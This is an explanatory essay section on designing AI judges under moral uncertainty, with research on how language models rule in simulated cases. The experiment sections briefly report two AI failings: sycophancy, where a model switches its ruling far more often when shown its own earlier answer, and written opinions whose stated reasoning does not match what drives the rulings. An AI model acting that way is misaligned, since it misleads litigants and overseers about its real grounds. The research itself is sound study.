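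### Maximising expected moral value

The calculation in the refugee case can be made general. The expected moral value of a ruling *r* is

EV(*r*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*V*ᵢ(*r*)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that theory *i* is correct and *V*ᵢ(*r*) is how good the ruling is according to that theory. Cox applies a formula of this kind to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. To do so it had to abandon the doctrine of "separate but equal", which it had accepted in 1896.

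Diomedes, an imaginary judge, is 70% confident in originalism, which requires him to follow the drafters' understanding of the Constitution. He has 20% confidence in common law constitutionalism, under which doctrine develops from case to case, and 10% in natural law, under which a court must abandon an immoral precedent. He scores the two rulings as follows.

| Ruling | Common law (20%) | Originalism (70%) | Natural law (10%) | Expected value |
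|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the doctrine | 8 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Keep it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.6 |

Diomedes votes to end segregation, against his favourite theory. But Cox notes that if originalism's score for keeping the doctrine were 7 instead of 6, the total for keeping it would rise to 5.3 and he would vote to keep segregation. Any method that weighs things will produce close calls, but Diomedes has no evidence that could settle whether the figure should be 6 or 7. Cox presents the method as a starting point and does not defend it.

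A deeper problem is that different theories may not share a scale. Suppose the rights theory in the refugee case counts late notice of a hearing as a wrong of 1, publishing someone's medical records as 10 and returning a refugee to torture as 100. The designer could just as well use 0.05, 0.5 and 5, since the ratios between the wrongs stay the same. But the expected badness of dismissing the appeal then drops from 10 to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is below the 0.9 for hearing it, so the system now dismisses the appeal. Neither theory determines which set of numbers to use.

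The designer could give every theory the same range. If the gap between the best and worst ruling in each case is 1, hearing the refugee's appeal has an expected wrongness of 0.9 and dismissing it 0.1, so the system again follows the most probable theory and ignores the stakes. If the designer instead fixes the range across all possible cases, the results depend on the worst wrong in each theory. A theory on which the worst wrong is a million times as bad as an ordinary one would then have almost no influence on ordinary cases. Cox concludes that attempts to reconcile different ranges either let the theory with the wider range outrank the other or fail to represent its whole ranking.

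Some duty-based theories have no degrees of wrongness, so a designer who assigns a finite penalty to violations has to invent the number. If the designer makes every penalty infinite instead, a theory with a 0.1% probability of being correct will determine the outcome of every case in which it forbids something.

Critics also object that a builder can be unsure which method for handling uncertainty is right, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on forever. Cox replies that the same regress can arise in ordinary decisions under risk, and people still find it worthwhile to improve their methods for making them.

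### A parliament of theories

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a method that does not need a common scale. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. If the delegates just voted for what their theory recommends, a theory with 60 of the 100 seats would win every time. Bostrom therefore has them bargain and act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

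Suppose 60 delegates represent welfare and 40 represent rights. The welfare delegates might care most about accident law, which affects the behaviour of millions of people, while the rights delegates might care most about punishment. They could agree that the Hand test will govern accidents and that no forecast may lengthen a prison sentence. Each side only has to compare the importance of the two issues by its own standards.

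A bargain like this is easier to defend in a legislature than in a courtroom. A man injured in an accident might lose his case because the rights delegates gave up accident law in return for a rule about sentencing, and no court could give him that reason. Dworkin objected to "checkerboard" laws, such as one that banned abortion only for women born in even-numbered years, even if they gave each side a fair share of what it wanted. Dividing the law by subject is less arbitrary than dividing it by birth year, but the injured man could still complain that he lost his case so that someone else could be protected.

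The result can also depend on what the delegates vote on. Cox adapts a puzzle about appeal courts from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In a standard version, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of seats.

| Theory | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
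| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the delegates vote on each issue, the defendant is liable. If they vote on the outcome, the defendant is not.

This is an example of what Cox calls the scope of choice, meaning how much to decide at once. A conventional program settles thousands of cases in advance, whereas a judge can settle them one at a time. Cox thinks a broad scope suits self-driving cars, because an emergency leaves no time to deliberate, but that courts may need a narrower one because part of their job is to confront hard cases. A litigant may reveal a fact that matters only under a theory the builder rejected, such as what will happen to the refugee after deportation. A program built on the builder's favourite theory will ignore that fact. A language model that applies several theories afresh in each case could take it into account, but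 would still need some way of weighing the theories.

### Rights as limits, with welfare inside them

Another way to combine theories is to give them different roles. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a social media post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War.

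1. In moral evaluation, the system identifies what matters about each option. The photograph shows a naked child who is still alive today, but it is also an important record of the horrors of war.
2. In moral assessment, it classifies the options. If preserving history matters most, only keeping the post is permissible. If the system instead gives removal 3 points and keeping the post 4, and any positive score is good enough, both are permissible.
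3. In moral decision, it chooses from the permissible options and may consider other things, such as efficiency.

A hybrid adjudicator would apply rights at the second stage and maximise welfare at the third, the same order used by Kim and colleagues' logical tests and the rights-based adjudicator described earlier. The hybrid is therefore much less of a compromise than it sounds. A builder who chose it would give rights-based theories a veto, even if they thought those theories only 10% likely to be true.

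The veto gives a sensible result in the refugee case. But suppose health officials want to take a drop of blood from a traveller who refuses, and the test could stop an epidemic that would kill thousands. If the right to refuse is absolute, the hybrid forbids the test even if thousands die as a result. The designer can add a threshold above which welfare prevails, but to set it they must decide how much welfare outweighs a right, which is the judgment the hybrid was meant to make unnecessary.

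A narrower hybrid would be easier to defend. It would treat as absolute only the limits that nearly every plausible theory supports in practice, such as the bans on torture and on knowingly convicting the innocent. A rule utilitarian can accept these too, so the builder gives up little whichever theory is true. Most of the disputed questions would remain open, including whether a judge may lengthen a sentence because of a forecast.

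When no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik say the machine might choose the least objectionable one, seek outside help or put off acting. Delay in court usually favors one side, since a newspaper, for example, can print a patient's records while the judge thinks. Seeking help is more promising. Cox points to "assistance games", in which a machine that is unsure of a person's objective acts cautiously and asks questions. A court's system could tell the judge that two theories conflict and which ruling each supports. But Solove and Matsumi warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so it would be safer for the system to ask for the judge's view before showing a draft ruling.

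### Applying enacted law

A designer could also leave moral choices to the legislature and have the system apply enacted law. Voters can remove legislators, and legislators can consult people who never appear in court, such as the future tenants in the eviction case. A legislature can also help tenants by paying their arrears with public money, whereas a court can only decide which party bears the loss. An engineer at a software company has no comparable authority to decide when hardship excuses a debt. Language models may suit this approach, since in some experiments they follow precedent more closely than judges do.

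In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas examines the best argument for machines that keep to the law. He adopts a "thin" conception of the rule of law, which consists of formal requirements and treats justice, rights and democracy as separate values. He uses the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's list of requirements: laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must follow them. Machines seem to do better on the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence, because they do not take bribes or rule more harshly after a football loss.

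The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas points out that a system could pass this test with rulings that conform to the law but are not guided by it. This difference matters most in unfamiliar cases. A system that matched the law in 10,000 tests because of something unrelated, such as a pattern in how lawyers write, may stop matching it when the pattern changes. Tasioulas doubts that machines can deliver even the consistency that their supporters promise.

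Congruence is also little help in hard cases, where there is no settled rule for the ruling to match. To keep judges out of lawmaking, a French law of 1790 required courts to consult the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. The Civil Code of 1804 instead made judges liable to prosecution if they refused to decide a case because the law was silent or unclear. If an AI adjudicator likewise referred every moral question to parliament, the divorcing couple with frozen embryos might wait years for a decision, and a law made to settle their dispute would be neither general nor prospective.

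The designer could instead have the court reject any request by default unless enacted law supports it. This works well in criminal cases, where the court would acquit if no statute clearly forbade what the defendant did, as many legal systems already require. It works badly for the couple, because one of them wants to use the embryos and the other wants to destroy them. Rejecting both requests would leave the embryos in the freezer, which mostly favours the person who does not want a child.

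Legislatures also leave moral choices to the courts. If a statute requires "reasonable care", an adjudicator that refused to judge what is reasonable would be disobeying the legislature. Enacted laws can conflict, too. In the aircraft case, deferring to the German parliament would have meant upholding its law, but the court struck that law down under the constitution, which is also enacted law.

Like the formalist's choice of method, deference to legislatures is a position on what judges ought to do, and Cox calls it "a very strong view". Someone building an AI judge can be as unsure about deference as about theories based on welfare or rights. In *Brown*, deference would have meant leaving segregation in place. But Southern states had kept most of their Black citizens from voting, so the usual democratic argument for deference didn't apply. Deference makes most sense when a legislature has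 dealt with the specific question and the people who bear the law's burden could vote in the elections that chose the legislators. Many debt cases meet both conditions, but hard cases by definition don't meet the first.

### Who may choose

The American Arbitration Association's rules require both parties to agree to use an AI arbitrator. If they knew its moral assumptions when they agreed, they can hardly object to them later. A criminal defendant has not agreed to be judged by an AI, so the choice of moral theory needs some other source of authority.

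One proposal is to collect moral judgments from the public and build the system to reflect them. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice elsewhere, because someone must still decide whose judgments count, how to collect them and how to combine them. Even combining them is more than a technical matter. Suppose 100 people rank the three possible rulings in the eviction case.

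| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Evict | Repayment plan | Cancel the debt |
| 35 | Cancel the debt | Repayment plan | Evict |
| 25 | Repayment plan | Cancel the debt | Evict |

If the ruling with the most first choices wins, the court evicts the tenant. If the top two go to a run-off, the repayment plan drops out and cancelling the debt beats eviction by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each of the others in a direct vote, the court orders the repayment plan, which beats eviction by 60 to 40 and cancelling the debt by 65 to 35. All three procedures are democratic, so the choice of procedure decides the ruling. The choice of participants matters just as much, since a survey about sentencing mostly reaches people who will never be sentenced.

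Whoever makes the choice should publish it. If a 10% weight on a rights theory determines whether the refugee's appeal succeeds, that weight is in effect part of the law, and Fuller's list requires laws to be public. The rulings may be a poor place to disclose it. In an imaginary case of Cox's, a bystander, Turner, diverts a runaway self-driving car from a crowd into a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge is evenly divided between two theories, one on which Primo obviously wins and one on which Turner does. Flipping a coin would be rational, but a ruling that admitted this would be wrong on both theories, because the case isn't a toss-up on either. The judge therefore writes an opinion that gives only one theory's reasons. A machine that weighs theories would have to do much the same, but its designers could publish the weights separately, before it decides any cases.

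The US Sentencing Commission could serve as a model for this. It drafts guidelines for federal sentences, and its amendments take effect unless Congress rejects them. Courts can also intervene. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory because the mandatory version had let judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. A similar commission could propose how many needless jailings a bail system should accept to prevent one serious crime, and invite objections before the system used the figure. But Congress can let an amendment take effect without a vote, so a ratio that decides who goes to jail could become law even if most members had never considered it.

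## What language models do when asked to judge

Researchers study how a language model judges by giving it the same case many times and changing one fact at a time. The most useful experiments repeat earlier ones on human judges, so the results can be compared directly.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. (Eric Posner is not the Richard Posner who proposed wealth maximisation.) The case simulated an appeal at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a man of aiding war crimes by sending people and supplies to the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed this help towards the crimes.

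Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that made such proof unnecessary, which supported the conviction. Others received one that required it, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was binding. The defendant was either Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

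Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

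The judges and GPT-4o differed sharply only when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic man. Most of the judges then reversed the conviction, but GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students, and that the judges are "realists", whose rulings also depend on things outside the law.

But GPT-4o was less formalist when the precedent supported reversal. It upheld the conviction anyway in 38 of 50 runs, and the students followed that precedent more often than it did. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards upholding convictions because appeal courts uphold most decisions. The judges' results are also uncertain, because only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version. Oddly, they upheld the sympathetic man's conviction about twice as often when the precedent supported reversing it.

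GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions and never discussed policy. The judges cited precedent in 61% of theirs and policy in 16%. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their rulings.

### Attempts to make the model judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions. They asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. They also told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was because real judges often do. Its opinions then mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the effect of precedent disappeared.

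Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o a famous article by Lon Fuller, in which five imaginary judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when told to decide Horvat's case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result the precedent already supported.

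Asking GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment made no difference either. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when the model was told to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this instruction brought the model closer to the judges, but by their description it made the model more likely to endorse the sympathetic man's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did.

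These failures matter to a designer who hopes to choose an AI judge's moral theory by describing it in the prompt, because the instruction may change the written opinion without changing the ruling.

### Newer models and a car accident

GPT-4o is an old model, released in May 2024. Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes appeal in 14 other set-ups, most of them with newer models, and in 12 the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Gemini responded to precedent but not to sympathy.

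Some other models did respond to sympathy, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say the cues were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

Because war crimes appeals are not typical work for a judge, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a second experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the experiment, a woman suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident while her friend is driving. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident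 happened. A South Dakota court follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived.

GPT-5 followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann defined it, in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while GPT-4o scored 90% and the human judges 52%. Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 still scored 100% when Posner and Saran told it that this was an experiment and that it should consider sympathy. The trend up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was towards stricter formalism, but OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

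The judges' 52% understates how well they did, because the South Dakota materials allow a court to depart from the law of the shared home for several reasons. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that every departure was a mistake. Their figures imply that judges followed the clear Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45% of the time.

Many of the departures also had a pattern. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas limit, although the law as defined required 46% of them to do so. The judges may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's award by two thirds, and the looser standard gave them more room to avoid it. Whether a court should want a machine without that reluctance depends on whether formalism is the right goal.

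### How far advocates can sway a model

Compliance with the law can't measure how well a judge decides hard cases. A good judge in such a case listens to both sides and can change their mind, but does not simply rule for the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models for this balance in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, using 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty set-ups of large and small models then acted as judges. Each read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and chose a winner.

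The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. If one advocate beats another in 75% of trials, for example, the judge scores 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

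A low score is not always a good sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when it used minimal reasoning, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its ruling in 58% of trials. If it had ruled at random by coin toss, its rulings would have differed 50% of the time. Reversing the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's ruling in 11% of trials. Much of that may be noise, since Gemini departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs even when it saw no arguments.

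Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge a single argument against its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched sides in 7% to 11% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 80%. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. A dispute between two parties mostly removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

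The legal content of the arguments explains part of the advocates' success. An advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Arguments based mainly on the text of the law also did better than those based mainly on its purpose. This fits the evidence of formalism, but advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them.

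Something besides the quality of the arguments may also affect the model judges' rankings. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, but neither graduate did.

Suttle and Lillis did not give the same arguments to human judges, who may be just as easy to sway. A model adds a problem, though, because a law firm with access to it could test a thousand drafts before filing one. In the eviction case, the landlord's lawyers could do this, while a tenant without a lawyer probably would not.

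### Welfare or promises

Following the law and being open to argument both fit many moral views. An experiment on contracts tests the choice between welfare and rights more directly. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to one buyer for $10,000, and a second buyer then offers $13,000. If the seller breaks the promise and pays the first buyer $1,000 to cover the loss, the seller is still $2,000 better off and the first buyer is no worse off. Lawyers call this an efficient breach. A welfare-based theorist will usually approve of it, but a rights theorist may say that the first buyer had a claim to the machine itself.

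Rizner, in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, summarises a study with Matthew Krzus that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract in such cases. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which a breach became profitable, so errors in arithmetic do not explain the difference. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI software.

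The models' leanings were not very stable. When the prompt told the model to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach about 28% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell by 21 percentage points, and GPT-5 stayed at 100%. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the average rate of recommending breach by 8.9 percentage points. Such a clause has a similar effect on people, who treat it as permission to break the contract and pay.

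These answers don't show that GPT-5 is a utilitarian. Rizner and Krzus asked it to advise the person who would profit from the breach, so a model that cared only about its client's money would give the same answer as one that cared about everyone's welfare. To distinguish the two, an experiment would need cases in which the breach harms others more than it benefits the client. Advising a client also differs from judging a case, and in the car accident case GPT-5 applied the limit on damages whenever the law required it, however badly the woman was hurt.

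### What people expect of machines

People might want a machine to put more weight on total welfare than a human should. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting it would save the four but kill another miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four decision-makers.

| Decision-maker | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
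|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The difference between the repairman and the plain robot could be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers lowered support by 8 to 13 points compared with the plain robot, and most of those differences were statistically significant.

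Chen and Xie review mixed findings on whether people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans. In one study, people were more willing to let a robot use one person as a means of saving others than to let a human do so. In another, about scarce resources, people more often wanted an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare. A series of 13 studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like the mine train, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

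The effect of mentioning the engineers is probably relevant to courts, although none of these dilemmas took place in one. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception and still object to making it a standing rule. An AI adjudicator's approach to such cases is a standing rule, and a public body that publishes the adjudicator's design makes the designers as visible as the engineers were. Their other explanation is that people object to letting a machine make this kind of decision at all, in which case a different moral theory would not satisfy them.

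### What it means to implement a theory

Saying that a learned system implements a welfare-based theory could mean that its opinions appeal to welfare, that its rulings match the theory, or that welfare is the reason it rules as it does. The experiments show that the reasoning in a written opinion can differ from the ruling or from the reason for it. When GPT-4o was asked to write like a legal realist, it did so, but its rulings didn't change. Sympathy apparently affected the human judges' decisions, even though they wrote like formalists.

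Rulings are better evidence than opinions, but they can also mislead. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard 100% of the time and the Wyoming rule 0% of the time. Posner and Saran suggest that it may always apply the law of the state where the parties live, regardless of the court's own law. Someone who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have wrongly concluded that it was a perfect formalist.

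A test for a moral theory therefore has to vary facts that matter under one theory but not another. In the lifeboat case, if a model convicts no matter how few false claims of necessity it is told to expect, it is not following the welfare-based adjudicator's calculation. The convictions might rest on the boy's right to life, or on a firm rule that is itself justified by its effects on welfare. More cases can narrow the possibilities, but a finite number of rulings will always fit more than one theory.

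### The right ruling for the wrong reason

Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that the reason behind a ruling matters even if every ruling is correct. Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict word for word what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain words tend to appear with certain others. That answer explains the ruling but isn't even an attempt to justify it. An economist's forecast would be just as good if it came from the monster, since economists also rely on correlations. A judge, however, owes Tom a decision made for reasons that could justify it. Afrouzi concludes that any AI that works by correlation has the same defect.

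Volokh would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuade expert lawyers, and he thinks it is enough for the machine to give good supporting reasons. Afrouzi answers that those reasons had nothing to do with how the machine reached its decision. In a hard case, several rulings may be defensible, and the court's choice gets its authority partly from how the court reached it. A human judge could supply the missing reasons by deciding every case afresh, but that would make the machine redundant.

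One reply is that human judges also hide their real reasons or don't know them. Afrouzi says this would discredit human judges without justifying the use of machines. That is true, but a society choosing between the two still needs to know which is worse. Juries are a harder problem because they decide serious cases in secret and give no reasons. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and suggests that juries decide only questions of fact, or that each juror at least has reasons. If these answers fail, Afrouzi would limit the argument to trials without juries.

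A deeper reply is that a system can work by correlation and still respond to reasons. Afrouzi accepts that judges reason even though their brains run on chemistry, because reasoning exists at a higher level. In a computer, Afrouzi puts statistical processing at that higher level, with only electrical activity beneath it. But here Afrouzi assumes that nothing like reasoning can arise from the statistics, which is the point in dispute.

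The car accident experiment provides some evidence against that assumption. GPT-5 changed its ruling when the place of the accident mattered under the court's law, but not when the parties became more or less likeable. Lawyers would use the same kind of evidence to decide whether a human judge had acted on a legal reason. This evidence does not show that the model understood why Wyoming has its rule, but many correct rulings by human judges do not show such understanding either.

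The argument is weakest against code-driven systems. Afrouzi would extend it to payment orders that judges copy from software. But if the software applies a written rule that a debtor must pay an undisputed debt, that rule is the actual basis of the order, and the people who wrote it can be asked to defend it.

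## How encoded rules can hold back legal change

The people who write a rule into software can defend it only while they still believe in it. If public norms change, somebody has to update the software, or it will keep producing rulings that few people would still accept. Courts that don't use software face the same problem, and they can address it in several ways without a legislature.

### How courts change the law without machines

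Judges most commonly change case law by distinguishing a precedent, which means finding a difference between the earlier case and the present one that justifies a different result. In the nineteenth century, American courts generally held that someone hurt by a defective product could sue only the person who sold it to them, not the manufacturer. In 1852 New York's highest court allowed a suit over a mislabelled poison, because poison is dangerous by nature. Later rulings allowed suits over a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. By 1916, when the same court let a driver sue Buick over a collapsed wheel, little was left of the old rule. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, points out that a chain of such cases can change the law dramatically even if no single case is memorable.

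A court can also overrule a precedent. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that states could punish consensual gay sex. Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake. By the time the Court overruled the decision in 2003, six of its nine members had joined since the 1986 ruling. Justice O'Connor, one of the other three, had voted to uphold the earlier law and now voted to strike down a similar one, though on narrower grounds.

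Finally, litigants bring new kinds of claims. A young woman sued after a flour company printed her portrait on thousands of posters without asking her. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected her claim because it did not recognise a right to privacy. Three years later Georgia's highest court accepted a similar claim from a man whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement, and most other states eventually recognised such a right.

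### One reading of the rule

Ordinarily a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and courts make the final decision on what it means. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that writing the rule as code merges these steps, because the programmer has to settle its meaning before any case arises.

Even a speed limit leaves programmers many choices. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from a car on an hour-long commute and asked each to write, alone, software that would issue mock tickets. Crootof reports that programs written to enforce the letter of the law issued 498.33 tickets on average, while those written to enforce its intent issued 1.50. The programs differed in whether they ignored small excesses, how much sensor error they assumed in the driver's favour, whether they treated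 a cluster of violations as one offence, and how long they waited between tickets. Results also varied among programmers given the same instructions. In the "letter" group, the standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around the average, was 453 tickets.

The experiment shows how much depends on the programmer's reading, and a British tenancy dispute shows how that reading can become outdated. A statute let someone take over a dead tenant's home if they had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband". In 1999 the House of Lords held that these words did not cover a same-sex partner. In 2004 it held that they did, although Parliament had not changed them, because a new human rights act required courts to read older statutes in line with people's rights where possible. A program that checked for one man and one woman would have kept giving the 1999 answer until somebody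 rewrote it.

Hildebrandt also asks what happens to people who must describe their situation in terms the software accepts. An online form would have offered the woman on the flour posters trespass, libel and breach of contract, none of which fit her complaint.

Loose enforcement lets a law fall out of use before anyone repeals it. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, but prosecutors had hardly used it for decades. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue for a similar reason that automated systems should keep some inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. Perfect enforcement might have ended the adultery law sooner, though, because many New Yorkers did not know it existed and would probably have demanded its repeal within weeks if software had started prosecuting them.

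Most of this applies to code-driven systems. A language model, however, can read a statute's text again in each case, along with any new ruling the lawyers submit.

### Cost, inertia and invisibility

Getting an institution to rewrite a program is much harder than the rewriting itself, a problem Crootof calls "technological-legal lock-in". An agency needs money and approval to change its software, its staff have organised their work around the old version, and groups that gain from the present rules may lobby to keep them. Crootof thinks this could make code as hard to change as written law, and could produce a "technological deep state" that hinders a new government's policies.

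Deakin (2002), in *Evolution for Our Time*, explains how old legal forms survive by using the standard example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Designers are thought to have chosen the layout to slow typists down, because the keys on early typewriters jammed. The jamming stopped long ago, but anyone who switches to a better layout has to relearn typing while everyone else keeps the old one.

People may also not notice that there is anything to change. They generally know when a legislature has passed a law, but a design can restrict them without any announcement. Crootof gives the example of American cities after the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that courts could not enforce agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers. Some communities used highways, railway tracks and zoning to keep neighbourhoods segregated, and people later described the segregation as a matter of choice.

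Secrecy seems to hold back legal change more than code does. If a bail system counts one needless jailing as half as bad as one serious crime, a critic who can read the program will find that ratio quickly, whereas estimating the ratio implied by a thousand judges' decisions might take years of research. But Crootof notes that trade secrets law lets companies withhold the information critics would need, so a court that buys a secret program gives up the main advantage of having its rules in code.

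### Learning from past rulings

Data-driven systems have no line of code that a reformer could rewrite to change a rule. If courts have decided a question the same way 10,000 times and the highest court then decides it the other way, every lower court must follow the new ruling. But for a model trained on all 10,001 decisions, that ruling is only one example among many. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns's observation that fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". *The Un-Modeled World* (2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. It argues that if the champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat AlphaGo, a program that normally outplays everyone, until it could retrain.

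The model can also learn norms nobody meant to teach it. Crootof cites Amazon's program for screening job applicants, which learned to mark women down because the company's successful employees had mostly been men.

This obstacle is weaker for recent language models than for older systems. GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident experiment suggests that a document in the prompt can outweigh a great deal of training. However, GPT-4o often went against precedent that favored reversal in the war crimes appeal. Engineers can also delete overruled cases from the training data or give them less weight.

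But a model that always follows existing law will follow bad precedents as well as good ones. In 1916, it would have rejected the Buick driver's claim if it had read the exception for poisons as covering only poisons. Markou, drawing on earlier work with Deakin, says machine learning can imitate the way courts correct errors on appeal, but not the way they stretch old legal language to fit new facts and so break with a precedent while applying it. His claim about what machine learning can't do now looks too strong, because in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, language models argued both sides of hard appeals and often persuaded other models. But models might not depart from settled law unless asked to.

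In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie argue that legal uncertainty favours the powerful, who can exploit it, and makes legal advice too expensive for everyone else. Markou replies that uncertainty also allows legal categories to adapt. In the eviction case, a tenant without a lawyer would benefit from knowing in advance how the court will rule, but would be worse off if the ruling is bad and no argument can change it.

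Past rulings can hold back human judges as well. Chesterman (2022) describes Chinese systems that show a judge similar cases before a decision and issue an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome departs significantly from past data. These warnings may well catch bribery and prejudice, but they would also have flagged the 1852 decision that first let someone sue the maker of a mislabelled poison.

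### Judges who learn, age and retire

Value updating is the gradual change in a court's values as its judges learn and age and new judges replace them. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, fear that AI adjudicators would stop this process. They note that the US Supreme Court seemed to change its views almost at once after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. No one had to instruct the judges to take these events into account. With an AI adjudicator, officials and programmers would have to notice the event, agree on what it implied and translate that into software, and they might lose some of the meaning in doing so.

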